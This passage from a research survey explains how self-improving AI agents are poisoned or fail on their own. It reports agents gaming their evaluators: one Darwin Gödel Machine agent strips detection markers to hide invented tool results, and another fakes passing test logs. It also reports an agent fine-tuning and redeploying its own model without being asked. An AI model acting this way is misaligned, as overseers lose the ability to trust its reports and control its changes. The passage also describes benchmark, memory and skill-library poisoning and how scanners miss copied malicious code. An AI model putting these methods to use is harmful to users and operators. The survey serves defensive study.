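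Results with Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, depended on the system. In the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, one run produced a tool that searched for trusted certificates, and the other produced one that switched off the check only on request. Neither agent passed more than 40% of the poisoned exercises, and neither wrote vulnerable code on the held-out tasks. In SICA and Hyperagents, the same model wrote vulnerable code every time. The scaffold clearly matters, but these systems differ in several ways, and the experiments do not show which difference was decisive. One possible factor is that an agent can ignore a tool more easily than an instruction in its own prompt.

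Weaker models did not make the attack easier either, because it works only if the model is good enough at improving its scaffold. Gpt-oss-120b could not drive SICA's self-improvement, and none of the three open models the researchers tried in Hyperagents produced a useful change.

Roesner and Kohno dropped three of their original five vulnerabilities before a full evolution because they did not work in early trials. These were a missing check on who may see a record, the execution of untrusted text as code, and a failure to recheck an address after a redirect. For each vulnerability, at most two of 40 proposals contained the flaw with either of the two models. Sometimes the proposal recommended a safe version instead. In other cases, the model already wrote the flaw without any poisoning. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, left out the redirect check in eight of ten solutions to the clean exercises.

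The fifth type was a backdoor that returned every record in a database when a request contained a certain word. When the benchmark included this backdoor without testing for it, the attack never succeeded. When the tests required it, one of two runs of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen3.5-397B produced an agent that wrote the backdoor in 12 of 30 solutions. The other run and all the other systems produced no backdoors. Roesner and Kohno found that the models tended to treat the backdoor as peculiar to the exercises, but readily used the familiar code for switching off certificate checks in other tasks.

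The researchers used these failures to choose two more vulnerabilities. The first was skipping the signature check on a JSON Web Token, a small file that can carry a user's identity. Without the check, an attacker can forge the token's contents. After one poisoned run per system, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine skipped the check in 43 of 48 solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15, while the original agents never did. The second was loading a configuration file in a way that can let it run malicious code. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine did this in all 30 solutions, while Hyperagents and SICA used a less dangerous but still weak setting in 23 and 9 of 30, respectively.

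The certificate attack had several advantages that the failed attacks lacked. The models knew the insecure code well but did not use it by default, the tests forced them to use it, and it caused no visible problem on ordinary tasks. Every exercise also contained the poison, which favoured the attack. An attacker trying to avoid suspicion might hide a few poisoned exercises among hundreds of normal ones, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether that would work. They also tested only three designs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes others, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

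### Further evolution on clean tasks

Roesner and Kohno tested persistence by taking one contaminated agent from each system and letting it evolve further on four different benchmarks. They then repeated the held-out tasks.

| Benchmark for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned exercises | 29/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
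| The clean exercises | 28/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| A benchmark built to remove this fault | 8/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The clean exercises had no real effect because code without a certificate check still works when the certificate is valid. The contaminated agents scored full marks on them, so nothing in their scores favoured a change. This differs from the averaging detector, where every clean reading pulls the centre back.

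The failure of the general security benchmark, CWEval, is more surprising. CWEval tests whether code is both correct and secure, and the researchers had added a task on certificate checking. That task supplied the web address only when the program ran, so its description never mentioned HTTPS. About half the time, the agent solved it without using the contaminated tool or instruction, so the benchmark did little to select against the fault. When a later task did mention HTTPS, the fault returned. SICA scored perfectly on the benchmark but still wrote vulnerable code in all 30 held-out solutions.

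This weakens a safeguard that Robeyns and colleagues suggest, which is to include safety tests in the benchmark and check each version before it makes the next one. Such a test can miss a fault if it does not reproduce the conditions that trigger it.

The benchmark built to remove the fault used the same style and cues as the poisoned exercises and penalised insecure code. The three systems responded differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a secure tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes still used it. SICA rewrote its instruction so that the agent would switch off the check only for servers with self-issued certificates. Hyperagents deleted the instruction. The defenders in this experiment knew exactly what the attacker had planted. The further evolutions were short (about ten generations for the Darwin Gödel Machine, four for SICA and five for Hyperagents), so longer ones might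 remove more of the fault.

### Review by language models

SICA's review committee consists of three language models with different instructions. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed switching off certificate checks everywhere. They treated it as a way to improve the benchmark score, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent's analysis described the practice as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the insecure guidance stayed.

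None of the committee's instructions mentioned security, so Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer to veto any change that raised a security problem. In the first generation, this reviewer approved the insecure change on the grounds that it applied only to test environments and that strict checking would make the agent fail there. The resulting agent wrote vulnerable code on half of the held-out tasks. In the next generation, the reviewer rejected a similar proposal because it put benchmark performance ahead of security, and all the resulting solutions were secure.

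That is one run of two generations, so it shows that a reviewer can help but not how reliably. The reviewer's demand in the second generation was also weak, because it was for the agent to try a checked connection first and fall back to an unchecked one if that failed. An impostor's invalid certificate would make the first attempt fail, so a program that followed this advice would connect to the impostor anyway.

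Asking the agent for secure code was not a reliable defence either. A contaminated Hyperagents agent still switched off the certificate check in a task with "secure" in its name. However, agents contaminated with the token-signature fault all wrote safe code when the task's name referred to security.

The benchmark also leaked its answers. The hidden tests and model answers were supposed to have been removed from each exercise's code repository, but they remained in the repository's history. In preliminary runs of Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 searched that history and found them. Its greater skill let it read the insecure model solution, which made it more vulnerable to the poison. Roesner and Kohno fixed the leak for their experiments, found the same problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and told the Hyperagents developers, who confirmed it.

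Ordinary access control would have prevented that leak, and other conventional measures would have helped against the main attack. As with image datasets, a published fingerprint could expose a doctored copy but not a benchmark malicious from the start. Roesner and Kohno acknowledge that standard tools for finding insecure code should easily detect a disabled certificate check in an evolved agent. They expect attackers to respond with subtler flaws, but their own failures suggest that these are harder to plant.

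### How far the compiler analogy holds

The clearest similarity to Thompson's attack is that clean input does not repair a contaminated builder, and inspecting that input does not show the user what an earlier version picked up.

Thompson's fault persists because his second piece of code reinserts it into every new compiler, whereas the agents' tools and instructions persist because each version inherits the previous version's scaffold and nothing rewards removing them. Nothing in these experiments suggests that an agent would restore a deleted instruction once the poisoned benchmark is gone.

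The agents' faults are also easier to find than Thompson's alteration, because they are in scripts and prompts that a person can read, while his alteration leaves no trace in the source code. Zhang and colleagues kept a record of every change in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, so a defender could in principle trace a fault to the version that introduced it.

Thompson's attack also works every time, whereas Roesner and Kohno's works only if the model generalises the insecure code, the scaffold stores it, and the agent then uses it. Changing only the model or only the scaffold sometimes reduced the number of vulnerable solutions from 30 to zero. An attacker who publishes a poisoned benchmark usually cannot choose which model or scaffold a victim will use.

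An instruction for a meta agent to restore the fault whenever it disappears would be closer to Thompson's second piece of code. Hyperagents could in principle contain such an instruction because its meta agent can rewrite itself, but Roesner and Kohno report none in any of their runs.

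## Attacks that persist in an agent's own memory and skills

An agent that writes its own memories and skills can accidentally restore a deleted fault, although nothing in the benchmark experiments suggested that an agent would. The agent may read a malicious item and store its own version where it will look during later tasks, so deleting the original does not remove the copies. An attacker may need only one email, web page or published skill to start this.

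### How one session affects the next

A language model keeps nothing between sessions unless its scaffold stores it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a common cycle. Before session $t$, the agent searches its memory $M_{t-1}$ for items that suit the user's request $x_t$ and adds them to the prompt:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

After the session, it updates its memory from the record $\tau_t$ of everything that happened, including any text that came from websites and tools:

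$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Suppose an email claims that the user wants the agent to copy every outgoing invoice to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the claim as a user preference, with no sign that it came from a stranger, and still follow it weeks later.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four occasions when agents write to memory. An agent may obey a direct request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to note whatever seems useful, summarise a long conversation when its context fills up, or turn a completed task into a skill, for example after working out a new procedure. A skill affects the agent's behaviour more directly than a remembered fact because the agent follows its steps. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat every step that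 ran without an error as sound. A step that sends data to an outsider can run without an error, so the agent may keep it and build further steps around it.

### From storage to action

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents stored a malicious instruction, retrieved it in later sessions and acted on it, using five open-source memory systems. They added malicious text to one tool result in the first of a series of tasks involving office work, travel, banking or team chat, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted is

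$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{retrieve}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{retrieve})$$

For the memory system A-MEM, this was $0.898 \times 0.234$, or 21%. In a second test, a language model refined the malicious text for each memory system by trial and error. A third test mixed the four kinds of task and started with about 50 harmless conversations in memory.

| Memory system | Runs in which memory stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the harmful action | With refined text | With mixed tasks and 50 earlier conversations |
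|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |

Failure to store the malicious text seldom stopped the attacks. Graphiti almost always stored it, but its searches return short statements about how things relate, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those statements left the malicious text out. Mem0 stored the text less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts and discards the rest.

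The earlier conversations competed with the poison for retrieval. Letta never acted on the poison and retrieved it in 7.9% of later tasks, compared with 55.7% in mixed tasks without those conversations. With Memora, the agent took the harmful action in only 5.3% of later tasks, but over runs averaging about 22 tasks, this added up to at least one harmful action in 45% of runs.

The contamination also spread within memory in all five systems. When an agent acted on a stored instruction, it could save a record of that session, which gave later searches another entry to find.

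How freely an agent writes and reads its memory strongly affects how often attacks persist. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same language model. Hermes saves more and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it chooses to search. Hermes stored false facts that looked like ordinary information in 64.5% of tests, and they influenced a later session in 42.1% of those cases, or 27% overall. For OpenClaw the overall figure was 0.5%. Only Hermes could turn experience into skills, and in about 36% of the tests of this ability, a malicious step entered a skill and affected a later session. The best of four filters designed to catch malicious instructions detected 84% of the conspicuous attacks but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or task records.

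### Copying malicious code from a skill library

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi et al., 2026) studies coding agents that write new tools by imitating old ones. For each problem, the agent retrieves the five skills whose descriptions match it best, reads their code, writes a new tool and saves it as a skill. The attacker's only step is to publish a few harmful skills in the library. The agent doesn't have to run them, because it can copy the harmful code into the tool it writes.

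Each planted skill combined a useful function, such as running tests, with code that collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. A wrapper made the harmful code look like required infrastructure, using a comment, a hook that ran the code whenever the useful function ran, and a call that ran it as soon as a program loaded the file. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a new malicious skill in 41.8% of tasks with the full wrapper and 11.1% without it, so the model sometimes copied harmful code even when nothing made it look required.

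The experimenters put eight planted skills among 232 legitimate ones and gave each of six models 153 problems from SWE-bench. The infection rate again depends on two steps:

$$P(\text{infect}) = P(\text{retrieve}) \times P(\text{copy} \mid \text{retrieve})$$

The agent retrieved at least one planted skill in 78.4% of tasks, whichever model it used. The models copied what they read in between 25.9% (GPT-OSS) and 53.3% (DeepSeek) of those tasks.

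| Model | Tasks that produced a new malicious skill | Control without wrapper or harmful code | Infection rate five rounds after deletion, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% | 0.02 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 11.8% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% | 1.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5% | 2.0% | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% | 0.03 |

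Each model wrote between 31 and 64 malicious skills. Including the eight the attacker had planted, the total was 4.9 to 9 times the original number. The control rates are above zero, probably because the matching rule also counted harmless code with a similar structure. But most of DeepSeek's copies were real infections, since the harmful code ran and contacted the experimenters' server in 62 of the 153 tasks.

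The 153 problems called for the kind of tool the attacker had planted. Over all 500 problems in the benchmark, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. An attacker can also rewrite the descriptions to suit one kind of problem. This raised the rate to as much as 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks, compared with 7 of 15 for the control) for Qwen3 on problems involving the testing tool pytest. Across all three kinds of problem that Wu and colleagues targeted, the rates ranged from 35% to 64%.

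### After the planted skills are gone

To test persistence, Wu and colleagues deleted the planted skills after the first round and ran five more. After each round, they replaced half of the library with skills the agent had just written. Qwen3's infection rate rose from 34.6% to 68%, even though none of the attacker's files were left. Gemma's rate rose slightly, Devstral's stayed about level, GPT-OSS's fell by half, and the other two models' rates fell almost to zero.

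Wu and colleagues explain the differences with a model from epidemiology. On average, each infected skill leads to this many new ones per round:

$$\rho = c\,q\,\varphi$$

Here $q$ is the number of tasks that retrieve the skill, $c$ is the share of those tasks in which the agent copies it, and $\varphi$ is the share of new skills that the library keeps. If four tasks retrieve the skill, the agent copies it in half of them, and the library keeps half of the copies, then $\rho = 1$ and the infection holds steady. When $\rho$ is below 1, the infection tends to die out.

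Qwen3 wrote general-purpose helpers, so infected skills kept appearing in about 65% of later tasks. DeepSeek copied more readily, but its tools were so specific to one problem that it retrieved no infected skill in 765 later tasks. The formula explains these outcomes better than it predicts them. Initial measurements gave $\rho = 5.5$ for DeepSeek, whose infection collapsed, and 7.3 for Qwen3, whose infection rate grew only about 1.15-fold per round. These measurements tested each infected skill separately, whereas in the real library many skills compete for the five places.

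### Why scanning submitted files misses the copies

Most defences for skill libraries inspect what outsiders submit. When an agent writes its own copy of a planted skill, the copy skips that check and has a new name chosen by the agent. A blocklist of every name in the planted skills matched none of 275 infected skills that agents wrote. Wu and colleagues also prove that a defence that looks only at submissions and calls to named skills cannot reduce copying once the agent has retrieved a planted skill, because it changes nothing the agent then reads or writes.

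The operator could run the same scanners on the agent's own files. This helped only as long as the attacker did not adapt.

| Detector | Planted skills caught | Agent-written copies caught | False alarms on the agent's clean skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner after a one-line change to the attack | 25% | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 25% | 2% | 7% |
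| Prompt-injection classifier | 100% | 11% | 43% |

The scanner recognised one common way of sending data over the internet, so replacing that line with an equivalent one hid most of the copies. A filter that blocked skills containing the known harmful pattern kept every copy out of the library. But the agent ran each new tool before saving it, so in 49 of the 153 tasks the harmful code had already contacted the server by the time the filter blocked it.

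### A warning in the prompt and a quarantine for new skills

Wu and colleagues propose a *counter-prompt*, a short passage in the agent's standing instructions. It warns that retrieved code may contain false claims about required infrastructure and tells the agent to write only what the task needs. Infection rates fell to at most 1.8% for all six models on two benchmarks, and the harmful code never ran. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one infection in 15 tasks. The agents also copied harmless helpers less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points, but no model completed significantly fewer tasks.

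The counter-prompt describes the features of this particular attack, so its success resembles that of the benchmark designed to remove one known fault. It still worked on DeepSeek when the attacker renamed the functions or changed the wrapper's style, but two vaguer warnings left the infection rate at about 30%. Nobody has tested the counter-prompt against an attacker who obtains its exact text and optimises the wrapper to defeat it.

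The second proposal is a *quarantine*. The agent can retrieve only skills that a curator has signed and logged, and everything the agent writes goes into a separate store that its searches do not reach. Wu and colleagues prove that an infected copy then has a negligible chance of reaching a later task. The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature, that the agent cannot get the curator to sign its work, and that quarantined code does not leak back through logs or summaries. They did not test the quarantine in practice. It would not stop the agent from running a malicious skill that the curator signed by mistake, or from making and running a first copy of that skill.

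The quarantine also removes much of the benefit of self-improvement, because the agent cannot reuse its own tools until someone approves them. If a curator reviewed DeepSeek's first round and missed 5% of its 64 malicious skills, about three would enter the searchable library. In a separate test, a single planted skill infected 19.6% of tasks. Signatures and change approval are conventional controls, but operators would have to apply them to the agent's own output as well as to outside submissions.

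### Poisoned experience that becomes a clean-looking skill

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who cannot write to the skill library and can only add to the agent's experience, the records of past tasks from which a language model extracts skills. One record describes backing up a music collection, but its steps send the collection to an outside address. The language model turned this record into two skills whose names don't suggest an attack, one for listing songs and one for emailing their details to a backup.

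Ying and colleagues claim that extraction has three effects:

- *Sanitization whitewashing*: the skill looks less malicious than the record it came from.
- *Cross-layer promotion*: one past experience becomes a procedure that the agent can select for later tasks without rereading the record.
- *Persistence isolation*: the skill remains after someone deletes the record, because the agent stores the two separately.

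They tested these claims on two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill. The data consisted of 65 poisoned records with an innocent-sounding purpose, 65 matching records with openly malicious wording, and 20 clean ones. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, did both the extraction and the judging.

In SkillX, the judge flagged 98.5% of the innocent-sounding poisoned records but only 11.4% of the 264 skills extracted from them. These percentages exaggerate how much harder the attack became to detect, because each record produced about four skills, some of which may have contained only harmless steps. The 30 flagged skills came from at most 30 of the 65 records, or 46%, still well below 98.5%. A simpler detector that searched for risky patterns flagged 29 records and 29 skills, so extraction may not have reduced the number of poisoned records it could catch.

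Harmless names and descriptions caused part of the judge's difficulty. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the content and 10% when it also saw the name and documentation.

SkillX also turned openly malicious records into skills, and the judge flagged only 27% of those skills. Anything2Skill, in the mode that treats records as documents, produced nothing from the openly malicious records but made skills from 27 of the 65 innocent-sounding ones. The judge flagged 44.4% of those skills, although it had flagged all of the original records. Records therefore needed a plausible purpose to get past Anything2Skill, while in SkillX a plausible purpose mainly made the attack harder to detect.

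The evidence that later tasks would use these skills is weaker. SkillX selected a skill that counted as a violation in 56.2% of 32 tasks related to the attacks and in 20% of 15 unrelated tasks, but 305 of the 356 skills in its library were poisoned. For Anything2Skill, the rate was 89.2%, and every skill in the library had been extracted from poisoned records. These tests scored the selected skills without running them. The scoring used the same two kinds of detector, so the successful skills were not necessarily the ones that had escaped detection. In a small additional check, the agent wrote code containing dangerous calls in three of four poisoned tasks.

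Ying and colleagues tested persistence on 25 tasks. Seventeen triggered a violation with the poisoned record directly in the prompt, and ten did with the extracted skills. After the researchers deleted the records, eight of those ten still did, which they report as 80% persistence. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but the result confirms that deleting the records does not remove the skills.

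### When agents share a library

When agents share a memory or skill library, a malicious input to one agent can affect the others. For example, one agent may read a malicious email and store a false preference in the shared memory, and another agent may then follow that preference. Deleting the email or resetting the first agent does not protect the second, because the false preference is still in the shared memory.

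Under the infection formula, sharing a skill library may make an outbreak worse if the library keeps everything the agents write. Suppose each infected skill leads to 0.3 new ones per round ($\rho = 0.3$) when one agent uses the library. If four similar agents share it and it keeps every new skill, four times as many tasks may retrieve the infected skill, which would raise $\rho$ to 1.2. If the library has a fixed size, it can keep only a quarter as large a share of the new skills, which cancels the increase and leaves $\rho$ at 0.3. The agents' clean skills also compete with infected ones for retrieval.

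A skill library shared by different models could be more vulnerable than the separate results suggest. Qwen3 writes infected skills that keep turning up in later tasks, and DeepSeek is the most likely to copy what it finds. Wu and colleagues gave each model its own library, so nobody has yet measured what happens when the two share one.

### How close the tests come to deployed agents

An attacker needs little access to plant the input for memory poisoning. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, although the agent still has to read it. Some earlier attacks needed much more. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one called Zombie Agents because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent. *MemPoison* (2026) treats selective storage as another obstacle to an attack. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) provides the evidence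 closest to everyday products. Outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store false memories about a user, and prompt-based defences worked inconsistently.

An attacker could also realistically publish a malicious skill. Wu and colleagues cite an audit that found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 on public marketplaces, or about 0.16%, compared with 3.3% of the library in their own main test. A planted skill competes with more skills in a larger library, although a description written for one kind of task can offset this. SkillJack requires the attacker to get a complete task record into the agent's experience, and Ying and colleagues added those records themselves. When Anything2Skill instead treated the records as conversations, it learned only from the user's messages and made skills from seven of the 65 innocent-sounding poisoned records.

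The agent's working routine matters as much as access. Wu and colleagues told their agents to write a reusable tool for every problem and did not let them call existing skills, so these agents had more opportunities to copy code than agents that mostly reuse their tools. Infection rates were similar in two production coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, but the experimenters gave them the same preselected skills to read. The tests therefore show that production agents can copy malicious code given to them, but not how often they would find it in their own searches.

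## Failures of self-modification without an attacker

In every attack described so far, someone supplied a false score, a poisoned document or a malicious skill. A learning system can reach a similar state without interference. Its update loop tries many changes and keeps those that score well, and some score well because they exploit a flaw in the evaluator or remove a safeguard that the evaluator does not measure.

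The notation for false fitness reports, where $f(x)$ is the true fitness and $\hat f(x)$ is the reported score, helps to separate such failures from attacks. Let $v(x)$ be the candidate's real value to its owner. A worker who falsifies a score makes $\hat f$ differ from $f$. When a loop fails without an attacker, every report is accurate, so $\hat f(x) = f(x)$, but $f$ rewards something other than $v$. For example, if the delivery firm scores its timetables by counting late deliveries, a timetable with no deliveries gets a perfect score. An attacker who publishes a poisoned benchmark creates the same gap between $f$ and $v$ on purpose.

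Automated search can find rare flaws that manual testing is unlikely to reveal. If one candidate in 100,000 happens to exploit a flaw, an engineer who tests five designs will almost certainly miss it. A program that breeds 100 candidates in each of 500 generations has about a 39% chance of producing at least one such candidate, and selection then makes more copies of it.

### Evolved candidates that exploited their tests

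*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary runs that went in unexpected directions. In one, from 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The fitness function penalised mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. The same software would have applied that force on a real ship.

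Another failure occurred in GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving patches. Its fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave it and every other candidate perfect marks. Unlike Feldt's candidates, which exploited an existing error in the simulator, this one damaged the evaluator. The answer files served as a trust anchor, but the candidates had permission to delete them.

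The third case concerns digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria, who was studying the effects of mutation, wanted to prevent them from evolving faster replication. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they met them. Ofria then randomised the inputs, but organisms that performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time still passed the test.

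A simple calculation shows why more testing might not have solved this. If a mutant uses its advantage on a share $q$ of occasions and the test observes it $k$ times, it passes with probability

$$(1-q)^k$$

A mutant with $q = 0.5$ passes a single observation half the time and all ten of ten observations about once in 1,000. But a mutant that uses its advantage on one occasion in eleven still passes all ten 39% of the time. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

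These cases come from 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The collection also leaves out any exploit that nobody noticed. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers intended to select for and what they actually selected for.

### A perfect score from missing markers

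An engineer can discard a bad aircraft controller and start again, but a self-modifying agent may build its next version on a change that succeeded by cheating. Dong and colleagues define self-evolution by this inheritance, requiring that an accepted change affect the state available to later versions.

When a conversation in the Darwin Gödel Machine grew very long, the system's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, although none had run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, the false log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its untested code as tested.

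Zhang and colleagues asked the system to solve this problem by modifying itself. They scored each new agent on three programming tasks. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of invented tool use, and then up to one more for using tools in every call to the language model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2. To detect invented tool use, the scaffold added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

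Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried measures such as deleting invented tool use from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it still invented tool use. It had removed the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector could no longer catch the problem. Zhang and colleagues call this *objective hacking*, optimising the measured objective without solving the underlying problem.

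The edit looked harmless because the new code still recorded each tool's name, input and result, and a comment described the change as a move to a structured format. The published account does not establish whether the language model meant to defeat the detector or was just tidying the code. Selection would reward the change either way, so an instruction not to cheat would not prevent the same edit from being made by accident.

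The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agent could see them. However, the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers these functions relied on.

Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem in the archive's record of changes. Sakana AI describes this instance as easy to detect. It may have been unusually so, because a perfect score after two modifications is suspicious and the final edit was short enough to read. The score alone would have made this agent a favoured parent, and its descendants would also have lacked the markers. In their main experiments on coding ability, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

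Outsiders have also had to find such faults after publication. Sakana AI's earlier AI CUDA Engineer combined and optimised code for graphics processors, with claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. According to Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025), a Twitter user examined the code and discovered that some of it was bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

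One of the few available rates of cheating comes from related work in which Anthropic's agents ran experiments to improve other models. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* reports that the company found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. People still chose the problems and judged the results, and the count includes only the cheating that Anthropic detected. If agents in an unsupervised loop cheated at that rate, independently in each run, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one case within 28 runs.

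The attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 did not involve a self-modifying system. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the incident began with runs of an evaluation called ExploitGym. Turing Post notes that the agents' shared message board gave them continuity without changing any individual model.

### Misevolution in four parts of an agent

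An agent can also become less safe without exploiting a flaw in its evaluator. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines *misevolution* as self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. The paper tests four routes to it: training the model, accumulating memory, creating or adopting tools, and changing the workflow that connects the steps of a task.

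For the memory route, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised useful strategies from them. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests, with and without those strategies in its prompt. For the workflow route, an optimiser spent 20 iterations improving how another agent solved programming exercises. In both cases, the researchers also tried adding a short corrective instruction. They told the memory agent to treat memories as references and decide independently.

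| Route and measure | Before | After evolution | With the corrective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The users in these tests made harmful requests, but nobody had tampered with the earlier evolution. The memory result is more surprising because the agent had learned only from routine programming. The comparison does not separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding a block of coding advice to the prompt, so unrelated advice might also have reduced refusals.

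The workflow result has a simpler possible explanation. The optimised workflow made three independent attempts at each task and then chose among them, and Shao and colleagues found that it could prefer a detailed harmful answer to a safer one. If the workflow refuses only when all three attempts refuse, and each refuses 36.3% of the time, the expected refusal rate is

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

The measured rate was 5.6%. The close match may be partly luck, since a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, so the attempts are not independent. Still, an ordinary method for improving accuracy can weaken refusals without changing the model.

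Training produced a more gradual decline in safety. In one system, a model set itself coding tasks and learned from solving them. Its safety scores tended to fall over 200 training steps, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one evolved model's safe-response rate from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level. After training on tasks chosen to address its own failures, a computer-operating agent started clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

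An agent could also learn from its memory to please users at their expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings. In one case, a medical agent recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot, because reassurance had succeeded before. Across seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8% with these histories and zero without them. The researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, so these figures measure how agents respond to biased experience, not how often they acquire it.

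In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. The test shows that a single incident can cause a sudden change, but it used only one model and ten queries at each checkpoint, so it gives no reliable estimate of the risk.

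In the tool experiment, each of 25 cases had two similar tasks. For example, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive of files, then used it on an archive that might contain a path leading outside the intended folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely, ranging from 56% to 76%. About half of these failures came from a vulnerable tool, and the rest came from using a sound tool without a necessary check. These rates do not isolate the effect of evolution, because the experiment did not include agents that write a new tool for each task.

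Shao and colleagues also tested an attack. They planted malicious code in copies of eight public software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The model that refused most often rejected only 7.28% of the 371 samples. Asking the models to assess safety first raised the refusal rate to about 69% for the two models with reported results.

### A repair that replaced the agent's own model

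Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent with access to model weights can change the model that runs it. In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, an experiment in which the same weights powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained.

The application had to translate ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented, and it initially got every held-out query wrong. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the shared model as one of Alibaba's Qwen models and gives the wording of the task. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries, asked it to make sure the system handled them, and gave it full command-line access. The task did not mention training or deployment. The agent identified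 the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version for the application and for future instances of itself.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and model weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

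Irregular also planted six invented values in the fine-tuning data, including an API key (a password for software), an email address and a home address. The updated model later reproduced those three without access to the original source. A company's file permissions might stop an employee from reading a file that contains a customer's address, but a model trained on that file could reveal the address to anyone allowed to ask it questions. In another test, the agent's fine-tuning removed a refusal the model had learned.

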